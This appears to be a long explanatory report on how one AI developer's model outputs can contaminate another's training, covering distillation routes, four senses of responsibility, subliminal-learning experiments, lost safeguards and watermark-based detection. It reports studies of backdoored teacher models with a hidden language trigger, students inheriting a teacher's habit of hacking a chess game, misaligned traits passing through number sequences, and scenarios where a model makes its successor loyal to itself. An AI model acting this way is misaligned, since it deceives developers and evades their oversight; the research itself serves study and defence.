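# Who is responsible when one AI developer's model outputs contaminate another's training

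## What does it mean for one developer's outputs to contaminate another's training?

Output contamination occurs when one AI developer's model outputs enter another developer's training data and give the second model unwanted traits or defects. This can happen because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, and other language models now write some of that text. The company whose model wrote the outputs is the upstream developer, and the company that trains on them is the downstream developer. The outputs often pass through an intermediary, such as a data vendor, a reseller of access to models, a website, or the host of a public dataset. A flaw in the upstream developer's model can therefore reach people who have dealt only with the downstream developer, which makes it unclear who should have prevented the harm and who should pay for it.

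Output contamination concerns what a model picks up from another model. Training on another model's text is not enough to count as contamination, since developers routinely do this on purpose and often get what they wanted from it. Output contamination also differs from "data contamination", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, applies to models that trained on the same questions researchers later use to test them. Training on those questions spoils the test.

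### How a model learns from text

A language model is, at its core, a very large collection of numbers called weights. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly more accurate. Developers repeat this step an enormous number of times, in stages.

The developer first pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not yet been trained to deal with users, which is the purpose of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and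 the training process rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. Human raters may judge the answers or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check may do so.

Much of a model's alignment comes from fine-tuning. Alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. A capable model can still be poorly aligned; it may contain the facts about which medicines are dangerous together, yet tell an anxious user what they want to hear. Developers test for such failures before release, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. A developer can therefore easily sell a flawed model without knowing about the flaw.

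Fine-tuning also takes a lot of human labour, which developers have reduced by using synthetic data, meaning training data produced by a model instead of by people. That model can be the developer's own. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which collects the Chinese developer DeepSeek's statements about its training, DeepSeek began fine-tuning its reasoning model R1 with thousands of worked solutions. Some came from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and human annotators cleaned those up.

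Distillation is one use of synthetic data. A developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger and more capable one, so that the student imitates the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. It takes surprisingly little text. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So another company's outputs may be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus and yet make up the whole of a fine-tuning set. (Whether a tiny share is also a harmless one is a separate, empirical matter.)

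One model's outputs can shape another model even when the second isn't trained to imitate them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way could acquire the grader's bad judgement even if its training data contained none of the grader's text.

### Four routes from one developer to another

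A developer can collect another company's model outputs by opening a paid account, sending prompts through the API (the interface that lets software use the model) and storing the answers. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk, testifying on April 30, 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his own AI company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. TechRound, citing The New York Times, quotes him as saying that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI technology and that "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." Neither article explains how xAI obtained the outputs, though querying is the obvious way to get them from a commercial service. Musk also told the court that it is standard practice to use other AIs to "validate" one's own. That is a weaker admission, because answers that a developer uses only to check a finished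 model never enter its training data.

A developer can also buy another model's outputs from a third party. American companies restrict where they sell access to their best models, and their prices are high for individuals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market of unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", to these two facts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators of such services often secretly save their customers' exchanges with the model, and unauthorised labs buy the transcripts to train on. This is one company's allegation about its rivals and should be weighed as such. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls the purchase of third-party conversations an "elusive vector", harder to stop than direct querying.

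A buyer may even be wrong about whose outputs it has bought. *Real Money, Fake Models* examines resellers' deceptive claims about which model they provide. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. If so, anyone who trained a model on those answers had no way of knowing that Anthropic was the upstream developer.

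A developer can take in another model's outputs by scraping the open web, without buying them or intending to copy them, because developers collect web pages in bulk for pretraining and people post chatbot answers on those pages. DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base, the base model beneath R1, only on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. In the same disclosure, which Stanford CRFM quotes, it reports that some pages held a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) adds that DeepSeek's researchers denied to the paper's referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, so readers have only its word for the denial. Its admission about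 web pages is easier to accept, because the same would be true of nearly any developer that crawls the recent web.

Or the upstream developer may permit the use. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, a standard and very permissive software licence, as Data Leverage's *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* noted that month. Anyone may download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train another model on what it writes. They don't need an account, and DeepSeek sees none of their requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that DeepSeek itself used R1's reasoning outputs to fine-tune smaller student models. A public dataset of model-written answers works much the same way when its licence allows training, except that the dataset's host is an intermediary.

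These routes differ mostly in what the two developers agreed to and what they knew. A developer that queries a service has accepted the provider's terms, and Data Leverage found that the large American companies' terms commonly forbade both automated extraction and the use of outputs to compete with the provider. A developer that scrapes a forum may have no agreement with the upstream developer and may not realise that the upstream model wrote the posts. Outputs can also reach one model by several routes. Data Leverage described it as likely that other models' outputs had reached R1's training data, but left open whether they came directly or by way of the open internet.

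### Developer A, developer B and an injured user

Suppose developer A offers a general-purpose assistant, and A's tests missed a flaw in its model. When a worried user asks whether two particular medicines are safe together, the answer tends to be yes, although the combination can cause internal bleeding. Developer B makes a cheaper assistant and fine-tunes it on 50,000 answers from A's model. B may have queried A's service, bought transcripts from a reseller, scraped a forum, or run an open version of A's model under a licence. B tests its own model, finds nothing wrong and releases it. A user asks B's assistant about the two medicines, takes both on its advice and ends up in hospital.

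The bad advice may be stated openly in the 50,000 answers, where a pharmacist would have spotted it, or it may not appear in them at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model sometimes acquires a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions the trait, such as strings of numbers. How much B could have prevented depends heavily on whether the bad advice was visible in the answers.

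B's model can cause harm even if it picked up no flaw from A's. Developers often add other software around a model, including filters that block harmful answers. If A's service has such a filter and B trains only on the text A's model produces, B's model comes without one. Anthropic made roughly this claim in February 2026, when it called illicitly distilled models "unlikely to retain" its safeguards; by September it was saying without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. If B's user is harmed for lack of a filter, the case against A is much weaker, because B left out the filter and A's outputs put nothing bad into B's model.

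### Four meanings of "responsible"

Being responsible for the user's injury can mean having caused it, owing compensation for it, having had a regulatory duty to prevent it, or being morally to blame for it.

Several parties can cause the same injury. It would not have happened without the flaw in A's model, B's decision to train on the answers, and B's decision to release the result. If a reseller supplied the answers, the sale was also a cause. A party can cause harm in this sense even if it was as careful as anyone could be.

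The law can require a party to pay compensation even if it was not at fault. B dealt with the user, the user can find B, and a legal system may require whoever sells a defective product to pay for the injuries it causes. B might then recover the money from a vendor that had promised clean data.

A regulatory duty applies before anyone is hurt. A statute could require every company that releases a model to test it, or every dataset host to record where its data came from. A company can breach such a duty without injuring anyone, and may still cause an injury even if it complies fully.

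Moral blame turns on what each party knew, or should have known, and did regardless.

All four kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties in a single case. Suppose a reseller saved its customers' conversations with A's model, ignored complaints about the medicine answers, and advertised the collection as checked by pharmacists. A dataset host distributed it without recording its origin, as the law in this imagined country requires hosts to do. B downloaded the data and took reasonable care, but the country's law makes sellers of defective products pay compensation even if they were careful. Then A's model was the source of the harm, B owes the compensation, the host broke its regulatory duty, and the reseller deserves most of the blame. These verdicts are consistent with each other, so the question "who is responsible?" has four defensible answers unless it specifies the kind of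 responsibility.

Small changes in the facts can change who is to blame. A bears serious blame if it discovered the flaw in March and kept selling access without a warning, as does B if it skipped its tests to meet a launch date. A would struggle to argue that it never expected anyone to train on its answers if Musk's testimony is right and AI companies generally distil one another's models. But A could have expected this without agreeing to it, and its terms may have forbidden it. Data Leverage argues that companies are inconsistent when they claim a right to train on almost anything but deny competitors the use of their outputs. That point has some force when A accuses B of taking outputs it had no right to, but it doesn't affect what either company owes the person in hospital.

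### The complaint in reverse

In most current disputes about training on another company's outputs, the company that produced the outputs complains that a rival copied it. In February, for example, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) reported a joint advisory in which three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) made the same kind of complaint. In these disputes the outputs are valuable, and the company that produced them is injured because a rival obtained cheaply what that company had paid to develop.

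Contamination raises the opposite complaint. Here B, or a user of B's model, objects that A's outputs were bad and did damage.

This changes who needs to prove that A's outputs are in B's training data. In a copying dispute, A tries to prove it and B has every reason to deny it. In a contamination dispute, B must prove it, and if B obtained the outputs in breach of A's terms, proving it means admitting the breach. A can also answer that it never offered its outputs as training data and told customers not to use them that way. This is a strong reply to B but a weak one to B's user, who accepted no terms from A and may never have heard of the company.

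The flaw in A's outputs can also be deliberate. Anthropic is developing safeguards meant to make its outputs less effective for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. Such a change is response alteration, and it targets rivals that copy the outputs. If it made a rival's model less safe as well as less capable, the rival's users would be exposed to a defect that A had introduced on purpose.

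## Can bad traits travel from one model to another through training data?

Bad traits can pass from one model to another through training data that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the experiments published so far, this effect is strong when the two models began as the same model, and weak or absent when they came from different developers. Training text that openly describes bad behaviour is a separate danger, because it can influence a model unrelated to the one that wrote it.

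### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud and colleagues published the best-known study of subliminal learning in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a preference unrelated to its task, such as a liking for owls. This teacher model then wrote only numbers, with no reference to owls. The researchers fine-tuned a student model on the numbers and asked it questions. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code.

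A reader would notice very little in such data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the procedure with an open model. They gave the teacher a handful of numbers, asked for up to ten more of at most three digits each, and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, went further with a cat-loving teacher and used a second model to look for numbers with any link to cats, such as 9 (for nine lives) or 99 97 116, the character codes that spell "cat".

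Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with negative associations from the training data, but the student still produced harmful outputs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. In one test, 29.55% of a student's answers were malicious after it trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher. A penalty during training cut this to 6.45%, but the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against.

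Cloud and colleagues cautioned that preferences for particular animals and trees are simple traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones. They trained a teacher model to have a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Student models trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on other prompts. A developer that tested such a student without using a woman's name would have missed the backdoor.

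In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Its students, again trained on numbers, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before this training.

These figures come from conditions that favoured transfer. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, which contain far more information than the finished text. When Dubiński and colleagues trained on text alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as much data and appeared on only 8.5% of the trigger prompts at the end of training.

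The student may also end up with a trait slightly different from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of their 900 comparisons, some other trait increased more than the one the teacher had. A developer that checks its model only for the upstream model's known flaw could miss a different flaw that its own model picked up.

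### From one developer's model to another's

All of the results so far come from a teacher and student that share a base model. Developers A and B could be in that position if both fine-tuned an openly released model such as Alibaba's Qwen. More often, each developer has its own base model, and the evidence for that case is much less alarming.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński and colleagues note. Blank and colleagues tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in both directions and with three animals. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often after training. The largest rise was from 11.9% to 13.2%, for dogs. By contrast, a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher named cats 67.7% of the time after training, up from 2.0%. Preferences also did not pass between Qwen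 models of different sizes.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a skill. Other copies of Qwen got better at counting letters when trained on unrelated text from a Qwen model that was good at it, but an NVIDIA model trained on that model's text scored 9.5%, no better than the 9.8% it scored before. Training the NVIDIA model directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%, which shows it could learn the skill.

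Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models. They ran thousands of trials with two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. In each trial, a teacher model that favoured some animal wrote number sequences, and a student model trained on them. They then measured how much more probability the student gave to the animal's name than a control student did after training on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights, training texts, sizes and architectures, but the gains were much smaller than between matching models.

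| Teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

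The real gap between the two situations is wider than the medians suggest, because the medians cover only runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students, whose teachers had no preference to pass on. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, nearly all runs passed that test, so 35.3 points describes the typical result. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% passed, and the median of 2.5 points leaves out all the runs that failed.

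The selection helped Tang and colleagues test whether transfer between families happens at all. They counted 774 successes between Pythia and OLMo. When they shuffled the labels to see what chance would produce, they got 229 or fewer in 95% of cases. So the effect is real, at least in these models. But most of the Pythia models have only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after enough training to damage the student's general command of language.

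Feng and colleagues came closest to testing transfer between two commercial developers' models. They had a Qwen model with a preference for cats write a million number sequences, then trained two students on them, a Qwen model and Meta's Llama. Before training, the Llama student never named cats in 1,000 answers; afterward, it named them in a few percent. The Qwen student named them in 57% to 80%, depending on the settings. Blank and colleagues had trained on only 10,000 sequences, which may explain why they saw no effect, though they also used a different pair of models. Feng and colleagues ran each setting only once at the larger scale, but their smaller runs showed the same gap.

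Numbers may also be an unusually poor medium for passing traits between developers' models. Other 2026 studies, which Tang and colleagues cite, found that preferences can pass between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering. But the filters may have missed traces of those preferences. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in two hundred rows of one of these datasets, which was written by a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism. With a stricter filter, students named Catholicism about half as often. This is mildly good news for developer B, because it can remove traces that a better filter can catch.

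The chance that a trait passes to B depends a lot on whether B has the teacher's probabilities or just its text. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of those pairs, the student learned more from the unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base model. B could use this method with downloaded weights, but not with bought transcripts, which contain no probabilities. This result is also easier to explain than the owl experiment, since the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference transferred once the researchers left those names out.

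### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared initialisation, where teacher and student start from the same weights. Under suitable conditions, the student's weights then move toward the teacher's as it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs, even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let *w* be the weights that both models start from, and let *t* be the small change that turned one copy into the teacher. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by roughly *Jt*, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output responds to a small change in each weight. Suppose the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. Its weights change by *s* = η*J*ᵀ*Jt*, where η is the size of the step. The product *s*·*t*, which is positive when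 the two changes point broadly the same way, equals η‖*Jt*‖². This cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment that Feng and colleagues repeated. A small network learns to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs get no training. A second network with the same starting weights then learns only to match the first network's spare outputs on images of random noise. The second network learns to recognise digits without having seen any.

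The mathematics shows that shared weights are sufficient for a trait to pass between models under certain conditions, and Tang and colleagues' results show that they aren't necessary. The mathematics also doesn't explain how numbers could hide a preference for owls. Blank and colleagues proposed steering-vector distillation as an explanation. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can push the model towards a behaviour, such as talking like a pirate, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes.

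To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote but left the instruction in place, and the students acquired almost no preference. When they removed the corresponding vector from a trained student, it lost more than half of its preference.

On this account, a vector that makes a model talk about cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the altered numbers. A copy of the same model can reproduce those numbers most easily by learning the vector, so it learns to talk about cats too. Another developer's model represents cats differently, so learning the same numbers doesn't have that effect. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's own vectors made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written.

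The theory works better for simple preferences than for anything complicated. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector for letter counting and reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. The vector also failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student still got some right. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate a steering vector when researchers used one to steer the teacher, but not when the teacher was only given an instruction.

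The theory also predicts that a trait won't pass if its vector can't steer the model, and Blank and colleagues gave preferences for rabbits and frogs in Qwen as examples. Feng and colleagues cast doubt on this prediction when they later transferred both preferences strongly in the same Qwen model by changing the training settings. In support of the theory, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that a constant shift in the student explained much of the effect when they used the student to guide an image generator. They could also identify nearly every student's trait from its weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) likewise looks for inherited traits in the changes to a student's weights.

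B's own training settings can determine whether a trait passes to its model. LoRA, a common low-compute way to fine-tune a model, leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. With 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, Feng and colleagues found that a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights they trained in full. With 500,000 sequences, full training also passed on the preference strongly, so the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA is wrong. The same dataset can therefore be nearly harmless to one buyer but not to another, and neither the seller nor the upstream developer can tell which by looking at the data.

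### Text that describes bad behaviour openly

If A's 50,000 answers plainly say that two dangerous medicines are safe together, that alone can explain why B's model repeats the claim, without any hidden signals. There is now also experimental evidence for a less obvious effect, that text about how AI systems behave can change how a model behaves.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most of the passages about AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

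The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered this rate to 31%. The rate rose to 51% with the documents about badly behaved AI and fell to 9% with the documents about well-behaved AI.

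The harmful effect was fragile. Tice and colleagues based their documents on one set of questions and held out a second set. On the second set, the bad documents made no difference (both versions scored 40%), while the good ones cut the rate to 6%. Fine-tuning for safety and helpfulness then removed the damage, and the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good documents survived fine-tuning, so such text is also of interest as a protective measure. But when the researchers added the bad documents late in pretraining instead of throughout, some of the harm remained after fine-tuning. They trained only one model per version, and two-option questions are a crude measure of how a model would act in real use.

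Tice and colleagues' experiment also moved text between developers, although they did not design it to test that. Six existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one from NVIDIA, wrote the nearly 15 million documents. The new models were trained from scratch and shared no weights with those six. The six models' own traits were irrelevant, because even a well-behaved model can write a story about a misbehaving one. If such a story later makes B's model worse, A's outputs have contributed to the harm even though A's model had no flaw.

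### Model collapse and lost safeguards

Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models over many generations. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In their experiments, rare material disappeared first, and later generations gradually began to produce nonsense. Other researchers soon replied that developers usually add synthetic text to human text instead of replacing the human text, and that keeping it largely prevents collapse.

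*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes collapse from subliminal learning. Collapse worsens a model's performance over repeated rounds of training, whereas a single round of distillation can pass on a trait without affecting performance. The repeated rounds matter most for responsibility, because if the web slowly fills with mediocre text from dozens of models, no single upstream developer has done anything a downstream developer could reasonably complain about.

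The loss of safeguards is a more immediate problem. A student trained on a service's text does not get the service's external filters, and it often fails to learn the teacher model's own refusals of dangerous requests. *DART* (2026) reports that a student learned its teacher's reasoning without the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may carry over explicit knowledge but lose implicit constraints. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, and attempts to make it break its safety rules succeeded 3.1% of the time. The training was meant to make the students safer, but small weaknesses in the teacher became notable failures in them.

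These results give some support to Anthropic's claim that illicitly distilled models lack its safeguards, but they don't show that the teacher's text is to blame. A student model often has its own safety training, which further training can weaken. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students from several model families became more willing to comply with harmful requests after distillation on entirely benign tasks. The prompt template, which the downstream developer chooses, made the damage worse. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people can have the same effect. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found students less safe than their teachers and traced part of the problem to the students' base models. A developer that fine-tunes on another company's answers and skips its own safety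 tests would have a hard time blaming those answers if its model turned out to be unsafe.

The damage is also not uniform. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models and found that the distilled models stereotyped more (10.50% against 4.91% on harmless prompts) but leaked much less private information in one test (5.12% against 22.36%). *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gained 25.3% on safety after training on answers from Qwen, a model from another family, though its reasoning got worse.

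### How far the experiments match real training

The strongest subliminal learning results apply to models with openly released weights. A downstream developer can start from the same base model as the upstream developer and read the teacher's probabilities directly. Both conditions helped traits pass between models. Licences that permit training on outputs make this lawful and easy, so the route with the least legal conflict may carry the most risk of hidden contamination.

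A developer that queries a rival's closed service usually gets text from a model with a different base from its own. The closest evidence comes from experiments between model families, which found weak transfer or none. The o1-mini result is also relevant here, as a warning about safeguards. Transcripts bought from a reseller should have similar effects, but they mix many customers, topics and perhaps models, and none of these experiments used them. For pages scraped from the web, the best evidence is the work of Tice and colleagues, in which model-written text made up about 1% of the training data. They chose that text for its subject, though, and none of these studies tested whether a subliminal signal survives when one model's writing is a tiny share of a web crawl.

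None of the experiments traced a harmful trait in a commercial model back to another developer's outputs. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much their results matter in production. Real distillation datasets are larger and more varied than theirs, and may contain text related to the trait, which could make transfer stronger. Zhao and Zhong leave closed frontier models to future work. Researchers also planted the traits in most of the teacher models, whereas a real upstream developer would pass on a flaw it had never noticed. Arthur Conmy's *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* (2026) sets out a way to study that case, starting from a trait that a released model already has, such as the high rate of negative emotion in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

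## Can anyone prove which model the contamination came from?

Investigators can sometimes prove that a developer trained its model on another model's outputs, especially if those outputs carried a watermark. Proving that the outputs caused a particular harmful trait is much harder, and most available tools don't test for it.

### Use and causation

In the earlier example, B's assistant wrongly told a user that two medicines were safe to take together. To trace the injury to A's model, a claimant must show that B trained on that model's answers (use) and that those answers caused the bad advice (causation).

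Even if there is proof that B trained on A's answers, the mistaken advice could have another cause. B's base model may have learned the same mistake from web pages, or B's own fine-tuning may have made the assistant too eager to reassure people. A's answers could even have made the mistake less common.

The most direct evidence of causation would come from an experiment. B could take the model it had before adding A's answers, train it on comparable answers from another source, and ask both versions about the medicines many times. Researchers who study subliminal learning make a similar comparison between a student model and a control student. Chance affects training, so B would need several runs of each version. Repeating the training is realistic for a fine-tuning set of 50,000 answers but not for a whole pretraining run. The experiment also depends on B's cooperation, because only B has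 the earlier model, the data and the training settings.

### How a watermark identifies a text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in generated text so that a test can later recognise it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple version. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without access to the model. The test is

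z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of green tokens to expect from a writer who knows nothing about the lists. The top line is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25, and 80 of the tokens are green. Chance alone would give about 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The surplus of 30 makes z about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

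Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that new Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermarking method, which the company adopted to comply with EU law. Where the model would otherwise choose at random between equally good words, the watermark uses a secret key and the last few words to make the choice. Someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text, but can't tell whether Claude wrote it or heavily edited it, or which customer received it.

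The mark is weak in short passages, code and factual statements, because they leave the model few choices of wording. A one-line answer about two medicines would be a poor test sample, so B could test thousands of A's answers together instead.

Without the key, it is hard to establish even whether a model has a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it watermarks, and found nothing in ten set-ups. A redesigned test did find the kind of shift in word choice that a watermark would produce. But an unmarked Qwen model showed an equally large shift, and Fable refused 44% of the requests in an uneven pattern, so the verdict under the planned criteria was "inconclusive". Later evidence favoured a watermark, because another Claude model developed a similar shift after Anthropic listed it as marked. Only Anthropic's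 own detector could settle the matter, and Desyatirikov had no access to it.

This is a serious problem for contamination claims because A holds the key needed to run the test. A can run the test itself when it accuses B of copying, but if B or an injured user accuses A of contamination, they need A to run it for them.

### The trace a watermark leaves in a model

Even if B has deleted its training text or refuses to produce it, a watermark in that text can leave a trace in B's model, which researchers call radioactivity. Tom Sander and colleagues, who introduced the idea for language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favours. To look for this preference, an investigator gives the model passages of text, records which token it predicts next at each point,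 and scores the predictions using the watermark's key. Sander and colleagues could detect training on watermarked text with high confidence, but found unmarked text difficult to trace in realistic conditions.

Investigators usually report a p-value, the probability of a detection score at least as high as the one observed if the model had never trained on the watermarked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ when 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked and the investigator had open access to the model. Detection also worked with closed access, as long as at least 10% of the data was watermarked.

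*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model wrote reasoning for 5,000 mathematics problems under each of three watermarks, including SynthID. The team then trained student models on the good solutions. All three watermarks passed to the students, and the p-value for the team's own watermark reached about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The team had advantages that a claimant might lack, including the secret key, the exact training text and the student's predictions. The teacher and student also both came from the Qwen family.

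Training improved the student with that extreme p-value, raising its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 64.5% to 79.9%. A tiny p-value makes it almost certain that a model trained on the marked text, but it doesn't measure whether the text did any harm.

A stronger trace doesn't imply a stronger inherited trait. In the 2025 thesis, full fine-tuning gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², while a version of LoRA gave weaker evidence, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹. Feng and colleagues found that LoRA could make a hidden preference much more likely to pass to a student model. The experiments used different models and data, but together they suggest that one training method could weaken the evidence that another model's outputs were used while strengthening the unwanted trait.

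Radioactivity tests can fail to detect training on watermarked text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) tried one on a model that had trained on watermarked test questions, at moderate watermark strength and with four repetitions, and detected nothing. The paper also notes that the two models need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and rival developers often use different ones.

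The tests can also wrongly implicate a developer. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), the usual calculation is valid only if the watermark acts on each token separately. Otherwise, a model that merely writes similar language can score suspiciously high.

A newer method, from *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), tests the text that a student writes. It flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the texts from two students of watermarked teachers, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for control students. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark can reach a student through an evaluator's scores alone and stays detectable after further training. This could matter if a developer uses a rival's model only to grade answers, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did with Claude.

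### Fingerprints in unmarked text

Much of the model-written text already in circulation has no watermark, so researchers have looked for patterns that a model picks up from the model whose outputs it was trained on. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself by measuring how well each version predicts text from several candidate sources. The likely source is the candidate whose text shows the largest gain in predictability from the earlier version to the later one.

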